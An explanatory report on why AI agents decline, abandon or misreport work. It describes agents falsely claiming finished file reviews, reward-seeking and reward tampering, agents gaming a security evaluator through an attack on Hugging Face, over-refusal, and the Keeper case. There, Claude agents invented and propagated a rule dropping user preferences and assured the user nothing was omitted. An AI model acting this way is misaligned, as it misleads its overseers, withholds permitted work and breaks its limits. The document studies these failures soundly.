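Language model agents can write that a job is done, an option much like the one-step completion mark. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this falsely. They gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them because of its security safeguards. The files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle at once, so lack of room could not explain a skipped file.

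Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent received at least one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final response with the record of what it had opened. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in a further 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files.

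The false claims hid missed defects from users. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that something was left to check.

In the invented scoring example, an agent that was better at the job still had an incentive to mark unfinished work as complete. Smyth and colleagues found a similar pattern within the Claude and GPT families, where more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to present an incomplete review as complete. Agents opened more files when they were required to share the work with subagents, extra copies that each take a portion. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the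 model.

Specification gaming would explain this well. As a job becomes longer or more tedious, doing it takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little. A grader that sees only a convincing summary gives both the same score, and might even give a lower score to an honest report of unfinished work. Goal misgeneralisation would explain it too. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, then the goals "finish the job" and "report the job as finished" led to the same scores, and a model could have learned either one. Smyth and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

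More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and in the file reviews 93.6% of their incomplete runs were still misleading. Nobody can tell how much the training helped without a version of GPT-5.6 trained differently for comparison.

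The percentages can't be assumed to hold for ordinary office jobs. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to strain an agent's thoroughness, because simpler sets of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour, and they refined the reviews mainly by testing Claude Opus. But the developers evidently regard the problem as real. Smyth and colleagues report that several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports for its models, include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

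An agent can also report unfinished work as done after a simple mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false claims by type and found that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated success. In one case the agent merged the code changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the delivery the user wanted had not happened. The agent had done nearly all of the hard work, and confusion about the destination explains its report at least as well as a reward for claiming success.

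### Whether a capable AI would alter its reward instead

A more capable agent might go beyond a false report and interfere with the process that produces its reward, which researchers call reward tampering. If tampering took 3 points of effort and brought in 10 points of reward, the invoice agent would net 7, compared with 1 for honest work. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, generalized this idea in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that was circulating by 2018. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports his proposal that a superintelligent AI would never take on a task if hacking its own reward function was easier. The name refers to the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Although it is called a theorem, nobody has proved it.

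*The Lebowski theorem charitable reads of anti AGI x risk* sets out the argument and the replies to it. Some people find the idea reassuring because they think an AI clever enough to remake the solar system to raise its score could surely find a quicker and safer way to raise it, and would then leave humanity alone. If they are right, the AI would not do its assigned work either.

Most alignment researchers reject this, for the reason Omohundro gave with his chess robot. A robot that values real wins would see no value in altering its tally, because that would not help it win any more chess. The post gives two responses that a defender of Lebowski could make. First, an agent rewarded for a tally has no reason to care what its designers meant the tally to measure. Second, if an AI could be relied on to grasp what winning at chess really means, it should be equally able to grasp what avoiding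 harm really means, which would make a safe AI easy to build. The critics answer that designers will have many chances to make mistakes when they build safeguards into an AI's goals, and that any one failure could be catastrophic.

A reader commenting on the post asked whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. Effort counts against a task only if the agent's objective subtracts points for it, as in the office example, where each step lost 1 point. Without such a penalty, an agent has no reason to prefer an easy route over a hard one that is equally certain to succeed. Real agents are not obviously lazy either. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation put a great deal of work into a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game the evaluator of a security test.

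*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes an earlier assumption in the argument, that a trained system wants reward at all. During reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If developers reward a robot for picking up trash, they strengthen its routines for recognising trash, looking for it and putting it away. Turner concludes that agents trained this way will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that reading a reward function as a utility function is usually a mistake.

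If Turner is right, an invoice agent could know how to tamper with its reward and have no motive to do so, because training gave it habits of opening files and comparing totals rather than a desire for reward. His account does much less to rule out false claims of completion. If the agent was sometimes rewarded during training for marking unfinished work "complete", training strengthened that habit along with the useful ones.

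*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection to Turner's claim from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest example would be a program that predicts the reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Language models don't obviously work this way, so experiments are needed to find out whether they track reward.

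Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran such an experiment on versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from late in training, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

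The late version's behaviour therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward, and this dependence grew during training. This counts against Turner's claim if he is taken to mean that trained models ignore reward. It doesn't refute his claim about what they value for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval as an end or as a means to something else. They also tested versions that had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

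Following the grader can lead a model to finish a task or to leave it unfinished. In the promise experiment, the late copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty usually kept its promise and therefore left the task unfinished. A model that cares about its grader's verdict will work hard if it believes the grader rewards completed work and checks for it. But if it believes a report on 300 invoices will score as well as a report on 10,000, it has a reason to stop at invoice 300.

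## Refusals written into the rules, and refusals that training spreads too far

Sometimes an AI declines work because its developer wanted it to. If invoice 301 contains a patient's medical history and the developer has told the agent not to process such records, the agent is right to skip it. But training can also spread a refusal, or a habit of stopping, to situations where the developer wanted the work done.

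### Refusals that developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and the constitution respectively, and they differ over whether a model should have goals of its own. In the late-2025 Model Spec, OpenAI allows its models only the goals that follow from their instructions, and rules out extra ones such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or policing other people's morals. It ranks its own rules above those of the company running a product, and those above the user's. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic hopes that its Claude models will hold good values as their own, but asks them to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight.

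Anthropic therefore leaves Claude more room to refuse on moral grounds. Claude may act as a conscientious objector and decline a task it judges seriously wrong, even if the order comes from Anthropic. But Claude may not back up its objection with deception, sabotage or resistance to retraining. Anthropic also says it would want to know if Claude disagreed with working for the company at all. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a refusal normally rests on a written limit, such as the ban on helping to make weapons of mass destruction.

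The companies largely agree on how a model should refuse. It should make clear that it isn't doing what the user asked, though it need not always explain why. It also should not pass off deliberately weak work as its best. An invoice agent that followed either document would leave the medical invoice unchecked and say so.

In August 2025, Anthropic also let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its chat app if a user remained abusive or kept asking for harmful material after Claude had tried several times to redirect them. Claude was not to do this if someone might be in danger, and the user could start a new conversation at once. Anthropic presented the feature as a precaution in case its models have welfare, and cited tests in which Claude had shown an aversion to harmful tasks. The permission is a rule, and it does not cover work that is merely dull, but how readily Claude uses it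 could partly reflect a preference.

A developer can also enforce a refusal from outside the model. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable for general use and Mythos for approved organisations. Fable has stricter classifiers, which are separate programs that check for high-risk requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The user doesn't get Fable's help, even though Fable itself did not decline the request.

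If the rule matches what the developer wanted, none of these refusals is a case of misspecification. They are also poor evidence of a preference, since a model trained to follow the rule would refuse regardless of its other dispositions. A rule that is too broad, however, is misspecified. If the office wanted to protect patients' histories but wrote "do not process medical information", the agent might refuse to check a clinic's bill for bandages.

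### How a correct reward can teach the wrong goal

A model can also refuse too much even when the rule and the reward are both correct. Goal misgeneralisation can cause this, just as the invoice agent could learn to stop at 300 if no training batch was larger. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extended the idea from earlier work on reinforcement learning to any learning system. Its main example is an agent that learned to follow a guide.

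The agent moved through a simulated landscape of obstacles and coloured spheres. It gained reward for visiting the spheres in the correct order and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. The order changed between episodes. During training the agent often had a partner, a program that already had the correct order. The agent could follow the partner instead of working out the order by trial and error, and after training it usually got the order right at the first attempt.

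The researchers then swapped the partner for one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward, even though its inputs included its reward so far. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so its skill at following made the result worse.

The reward had been correct throughout. The designers had paid the agent only for visiting the right spheres, never for following. But in training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" led to the same behaviour. If A and B are two versions of a network that have learned these two goals, and s is the score, then

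s(A, training) ≈ s(B, training), but s(A, new situation) > s(B, new situation).

Training selects on the left-hand comparison, which doesn't distinguish between the versions, so which one emerges depends on chance and on the built-in biases of the network and the training method.

Shah and colleagues count a failure in a new setting as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is still capable of the intended task and its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a loss of ability, since the agent no longer did anything coherent. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

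In another of their experiments, an agent kept taking a precaution after it was no longer needed. In a simple grid world, the agent gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into it. One version trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step test episodes, the trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early. The 25-step version kept collecting shields anyway, and gathered fewer apples than a version trained on 200-step episodes. A third version, trained on 100-step episodes, had met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one.

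The shield collector had enough information to learn the right goal, because in training it had earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have scored well in 25 steps, so it had little pressure to learn the difference. A longer run exposed the mistake.

Language models can show the same pattern without any further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown letters and then solved a sum. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns well. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question first. An invoice agent with that habit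 would pass part of its work back to the clerk by asking unnecessary questions.

These examples show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how often. Shah and colleagues designed many of the examples to produce it, and call for research into how likely it is in practice.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In a standard example, a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program, and the model refuses because of the word "kill".

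Suppose a developer rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering ordinary ones. If most of the harmful requests in training contain alarming words and most of the ordinary ones don't, the model can score nearly as well by refusing requests with alarming words as by refusing harmful ones. A model that learns to react to the words may refuse a programmer who asks about killing a process, even though it knows how to stop a program and would explain it if the question used the word "stop". The case therefore meets the conditions for goal misgeneralisation.

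Misspecification can produce the same refusal. If the raters penalized harmful answers heavily and needless refusals hardly at all, the model learned exactly the behavior they rewarded. Shah and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a model that complied too readily. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such answers. Shah and colleagues left open which explanation was right, and nobody can identify the cause of a given case of over-refusal without knowing how the developer scored refusals.

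Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests written to look harmful. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 of these. It also has 200 unsafe requests, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones alone. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe requests. Because the model dates from 2023 and the requests were designed to provoke needless refusals, that figure is weak evidence of how often users of current models meet one.

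With classifiers, much depends on which percentage a company reports. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 999 harmless requests along with the 95 harmful ones. Only 1% of harmless requests meet a refusal, but 91% of the refusals are mistakes. (These numbers are invented.)

Anthropic deliberately accepts some mistakes of this kind. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. Anthropic's choice of threshold is enough to explain this over-refusal, without assuming goal misgeneralisation or a preference in the model.

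In the most recent figures, reported by Help Net Security, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing with Fable 5.2 in November 2026 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. But the drop doesn't show what share of the remaining blocks are mistaken. If the invented classifier cut its blocks by 55% and still caught the same 95 harmful requests, it would block 397 harmless ones, and about four in five of its refusals would still be mistakes.

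Refusals by the model itself can be inconsistent. Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) describes a writer who asked Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, and kept refusing after several explanations. The writer then entered the same prompts in a new conversation, and Claude did the work. One person's experience can't establish a rate, but it shows why a single refusal is a poor guide to a model's goals or preferences. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a researcher has to repeat the request many times and count the refusals.

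The usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is more varied training, which here means including harmless requests that look harmful. Shah and colleagues point out that developers would have to anticipate every kind of variety that matters. They also discuss training several models and deferring to a human whenever the models disagree, but warn that requiring unanimity can make this too conservative. An invoice agent built that way might refer every unusual invoice to a human, including harmless ones it would otherwise have refused.

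### Stopping before the work is done

Complaints that a model had grown lazy first became widely known in late 2023, when users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, reported that it wrote outlines instead of finished code or told them to fill in the rest themselves. In December, OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended the change. In January 2024, it released a preview version meant to leave fewer tasks unfinished, but did not publish a cause.

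One popular guess was that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people slow down in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, told the model in some requests that it was May and in others that it was December. The December answers averaged 4,086 characters, about 5% fewer than the May average of 4,298. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, tried to reproduce the result and found no significant effect. Even if the difference was real, it would hardly explain missing sections of code.

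A clearer case came in 2025, when Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition found that the model tracked how much room was left in its context window, the limited amount of text it can handle at once, but consistently underestimated it. As the model neared its estimated limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room to spare. Cognition called this "context anxiety", though the behaviour isn't evidence of a feeling.

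The company's fix helps identify the cause. It switched on a context window of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) but let the model use only 200,000. The model then seemed to have plenty of room and worked normally. The task had not changed, so the model's mistaken estimate of its remaining room is a much better explanation than dislike of the task.

Training may have taught the model to wrap up quickly when room is short, since a run that hits the limit before delivering anything probably scores nothing. The habit becomes harmful when the model misjudges how much room it has. Whether this counts as goal misgeneralisation is debatable, because a model that wanted to deliver as much as possible would also wrap up early if it made the same mistake.

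In the business tasks, some agents submitted their answers with most of their allowance unused. They may have learned this habit on short jobs, as the shield collector learned its habit in short episodes, but nobody has shown this. A developer could test it by training otherwise identical models on short and long jobs and comparing where they stop.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made the model less useful for building advanced language models, and it did not tell users when those safeguards were active. Users usually have to guess why a model does poor work, and this release gave them grounds to suspect that the cause was deliberate.

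Anthropic did describe them in the model's 319-page system card, in a passage that Willison (2026) highlighted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage covered requests about pretraining systems, infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic's reason was that recent models had become able to speed up their own development. It added that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service.

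Anthropic's safeguards could alter the prompt before Fable read it, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the network's internal activity in a chosen direction), or use a small amount of extra training to change only a few of the model's adjustable numbers. Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

The original system card described the limits and stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic hid only whether a limit applied to a particular answer. Some coverage got these details wrong, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, which says that Fable quietly sent requests to a weaker model and that the documentation omitted the restriction.

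Open-source researchers objected, and Fortune reports that AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic did too. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. The small percentage was little comfort, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not find out whether it was one of the three in 10,000.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off. It kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the model through their own software would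 receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic also revised the system card and noted in its list of changes that the welfare concerns it had raised applied to the earlier version of the safeguards.

Of the five ways of declining work, the hidden one was to reduce effort while giving an answer that looked cooperative. A company policy caused this. Anthropic had told Claude in its constitution not to present watered-down work as its best, and then built a product that could present work that way without the model choosing to.

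### The sabotage allegations of November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On 24 November the developer Pietro Schirano claimed on X that Claude models try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano had built a tool that sent AI research tasks to models from OpenAI or Google instead.

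Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, responded the next day. Pearl (2026) quotes him in the Gizmodo report *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* as denying that Anthropic degrades answers about AI research while the model is in use. But he confirmed that the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training, including work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. He put the result at roughly the level of Opus 5.5.

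A limit of this kind makes the model less able to do the work, so it counts as inability rather than refusal, though users may find it hard to tell which they are seeing. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which draws on TechCrunch's report of the dispute, adds that Anthropic's documentation describes ordinary programming as unaffected.

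More accusations followed on 27 November, when a developer who posts as Astropulse showed pictures from two image generators he had trained. The one built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He accused Claude of ignoring his instructions and slowing the training. Arbus objected that the comparison was unfair because the Neon session had started from Claude's work, and asked for the session records. If Arbus is right, Neon may have benefited from that work, but that wouldn't explain why Claude's version failed.

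The most detailed allegation came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the AI matchmaking company Keeper. He accused Claude of discarding members' stated preferences about skin tone and of sabotaging a model that estimated IQ. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets out the timeline he published.

| Date | Events by Kozloski's account |
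|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks, including skin tone |
| 20 October | Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep each preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, helper agents had set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait" and then added skin tone |
| 22 October | Claude told the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later a review agent left the decision to a human, but the agent fixing the code deleted them |
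| 19 November | Claude drafted a message assuring the lead that nothing had been left out. Its notes from 11 minutes later record that a seventh of the members in a sample had no preferences about looks that the code could use |
| 20 November | Another agent applied the rule to a new task |

If the account is accurate, Claude left part of an assigned task undone and sometimes reported that it had finished it. Kozloski supported the account with redacted exhibits, including a code change that listed Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author. But the evidence that Claude deliberately hid this is weaker than the evidence that it broke an instruction. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that the fix dropped the preferences, and that the summary sent for code review mentioned it in one line. Kozloski replied that no human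 had read every line of the code, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

The damage also fits a crude rule better than a considered moral objection. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who wanted "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes as well. It also discarded preferences about features Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

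Goal misgeneralisation could explain where such a rule came from. In hiring or lending, owners and the law often require software to ignore ethnicity. A model that had learned "leave protected traits out of decisions about people" from cases like those might apply the rule in a dating service whose owner had told it to use those traits. Neither Keeper nor Anthropic has tested this hypothesis.

Other users' audits are harder to interpret. A developer called Wappy asked Neon to find where Opus had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". Kozloski had likewise told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. An auditor asked to find sabotage may label ordinary errors as sabotage. Neither audit included a comparison with similar code by another model, reviewed without any hint about who wrote it.

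Claude's confessions are no better as evidence. One user got it to write that the Keeper case was sabotage, though it added that it couldn't confirm or rule out a motive. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, objected that chatbots almost always apologise when challenged, even if they made the right choice. Breunig also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of the field.

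In a longer reply published late on 27 November, Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its internal work. The company advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and remove those it no longer needed. It also promised to correct the problem in future models, but gave no date.

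Overcaution resembles the shield collector's mistake. A rule such as "don't change the database until the tests pass" can be sensible early in a job and pointless later. If training rewarded Claude for keeping to such rules in shorter tasks, Claude might not have learned when to drop them. A simpler possible explanation is that once an agent writes a rule into its notes, the agent and any helper that receives the notes will read the rule at every later step, much as they would an instruction from the user. Either explanation would fit Keeper's timeline, in which one agent's label turned up in another agent's task a month later.

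The overcaution explanation has some support beyond Anthropic's word. The Keeper change came from Opus 5.5, which, according to Arbus, did not have Fable 5.2's training limits, and a dating service's preferences have nothing to do with building advanced language models. June's hidden safeguards and November's limits therefore do not easily explain the change. But Arbus offered overcaution as an explanation for only some of the reports, and Anthropic published no measurement of how often it happens.

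Complaints about AI research are harder to sort out because several causes could contribute in the same session. Citing Anthropic's system card, Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. The percentage alone can't show whether the model lacked the skill, had a habit of stopping or was following a rule. Mythos 5.2 also shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, so the limits set in training may have affected both.

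By 29 November, Anthropic had admitted to the hidden limits of June and the training limits in Fable 5.2, and had acknowledged that overcaution was a fault. Deliberate sabotage by the company or the model remained an allegation. Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who posts as Beff Jezos, asked Anthropic for outside audits. Controlled comparisons could settle much of the dispute, though more screenshots probably could not.

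### Refusing without doing damage

The form of a refusal affects how much harm it does, whatever its cause. The day before Kozloski's posts, hadad (2026) argued in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* that an AI should stop, tell the user that it won't continue, and take no action against the user. The post's examples of going further include an agent that locked someone out of their own system, and agents that write notes to prevent other copies from completing a task. Any decision to close an account or inform the authorities should belong to the provider.

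Because developers train refusals in the same way as other behaviour, hadad argues that a model that learns to work against users it disapproves of may do so in cases its developers never had in mind. This is a prediction of goal misgeneralisation, based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

The security argument is that anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to trigger its refusal. If the invoice agent would lock the accounts system when it suspected fraud, an attacker could shut down the office by sending one invoice that looked fraudulent. If the agent only declined to process that invoice, the attacker would gain very little. Mistakes would do harm too. In hadad's hypothetical example, an agent misreads routine maintenance as an attack and locks a hospital's medical records. Criminals could run their agents in isolated systems where a lockout wouldn't hurt them.

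A visible refusal tells a bad actor that a safeguard exists and lets them try other wordings until one gets through. Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for hiding the limits in June, and it is a serious one for restrictions on dangerous knowledge. But a hidden refusal harms everyone else, who may pay for weak answers, build on them and lose the ability to tell a limit from a mistake. A company can also tell users that it has blocked a request while keeping the details of its detection methods secret.

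Even an open refusal can do damage if it comes halfway through a job. An agent that has moved half the suppliers to a new payment system and then stops may leave the office unable to pay anyone. It should object before it starts if it can, and otherwise bring the work to a safe state before stopping. The agent that finds the medical record at invoice 301 can easily avoid such damage by setting that invoice aside, reporting it, and checking the remaining 9,699.

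## Which tasks language models choose when given a choice

A written rule, a safety filter or a habit from training can each make a model refuse a task, so a refusal may not reflect a preference. Researchers test preferences more directly by offering a model two tasks, letting it pick one, and repeating this hundreds of times with different pairs. The choices often produce a clear ranking, but it is less certain what the ranking implies about declining work, because the model must pick one task and cannot turn down both.

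### How researchers measure a preference

The simplest way to find out which tasks a model prefers is to ask it. In 2025 Eleos AI Research, an outside group, interviewed Claude Opus 4 about its own welfare before release. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the model speculated that repetitive, low-value tasks could make its situation worse. But Eleos also found that simple changes to the prompt could move the model from calling itself a person to calling itself a pattern-matching system. Training can shape such answers too. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained in how to answer them.

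A stated preference is what a model says it would choose, and a revealed preference is what it chooses when it must act on the choice. To measure revealed preferences, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that described two tasks, A and B, and told the model to write its choice on the first line and then do that task. They compare this to economics experiments in which people receive what they pick and so have a reason to choose truthfully. The comparison is loose because nobody knows whether a model is worse off doing one task rather than another, but the model's choice does at least determine which task it is told to do.

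To turn many choices into a ranking, researchers commonly fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each task a score, β. The chance of choosing task i over task j is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

If two tasks have equal scores, the model chooses each half the time. Wang and colleagues multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to put them on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. When two tasks are d Elo points apart, the model chooses the higher-rated one with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). That is 64% of the time for a gap of 100 points and 97% for a gap of 600.

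Many models tend to choose whichever task comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of what it is, which makes their preferences harder to measure. Researchers therefore randomise the order and add a term to the formula to measure this bias. Suppose a model rates metaphor-writing 100 points above invoice checking, but also has a 200-point bias towards the first option. It will choose metaphors 85% of the time when they come first and 36% of the time when they come second, so always putting them second in a test would make it look as if the model preferred invoice checking.

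Some real models lean much further than that. On office tasks, Wang and colleagues measured a lean of 964 points towards the first option in Llama 3.3 70B. By the formula, a task that this model rated 600 points above the other would still lose about 89% of the time if it came second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned 639 points towards the second option. Models that could reason before answering leaned less, by an average of 101 points in either direction, compared with 417 for models that could not.

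### Tedious work and creative work

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first of their three experiments, the model chose between two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other, such as converting 40 temperatures or 80.

Three of the tasks were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, putting words in alphabetical order, and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors, and joke expansions of real acronyms. The lists ranged from 5 or 10 items to 80 or 160, except for the metaphor lists, which stopped at 16 or 32 because each metaphor takes more text. Each model made 900 choices.

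A model might pick the shorter list just because it tends to keep its output short. To control for this, the researchers compared tedious and creative jobs at the same output length. For each model and job, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of picking the shorter list changed as the lists grew, then averaged the curve over the model's usual range of lengths. A model's tedium gap is its average for tedious jobs minus its average for creative jobs. If a model picked the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious jobs and 50% of the time for creative jobs, its gap would be 0.3.

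The models usually picked the shorter list more often when the work was tedious, and this difference was larger in models that scored higher on a general index of capability. The correlation between the difference and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that do not reason, which is not statistically significant with so few models (p = 0.10). The researchers also tried six other measures of capability, some of which covered only six or seven of the nine models. The correlations stayed positive but ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for the reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others, so the evidence for a trend is decent but its strength is uncertain.

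Among models that do not reason, the gap grew because the more capable ones picked shorter tedious lists. Among reasoning models, the more capable ones also picked longer creative lists. Part of the reasoning models' "tedium aversion" is therefore a preference for writing more metaphors, which would not lead an invoice agent to skip any work.

Wang and colleagues argue that the gap cannot come from saving tokens, because then the models would have avoided long creative lists too. That seems right, but the two kinds of job differ in more than tedium, since conversions have correct answers and metaphors don't. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 and a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160. The prompt also told models not to show any working, which makes a long mechanical list harder. Training that rewards correct answers could have taught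 a model to choose the list it was more likely to get entirely right. That would produce a tedium gap even if the model had no aversion to tedium.

The trend with capability counts somewhat against this explanation. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and at 99.9% accuracy per item, the chance of a perfect list is 92% for the short list and 85% for the long one. The short list's advantage shrinks from 25 percentage points to 7, so the better model has less reason to prefer it. But a better model may be better at anticipating its own mistakes. An experiment could separate the two explanations by using dull work that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list of words, or by letting the model sort the words with a short program.

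None of the models declined work in this experiment. Their instructions were to pick one list, so a model that converted 40 temperatures instead of 80 did everything it was asked to do. The invoice agent doesn't have that choice, because the office has told it to check all 10,000 invoices.

### "Leisure", unwelcome truths and occupations

In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 real questions from the website Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and factual lookup. They added 20 questions they called "leisure". They asked models to write on a topic of their choice, then had Llama 3.3 70B write a casual question that might have prompted each piece. For an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi, for instance, it wrote a question about what makes fungi so special.

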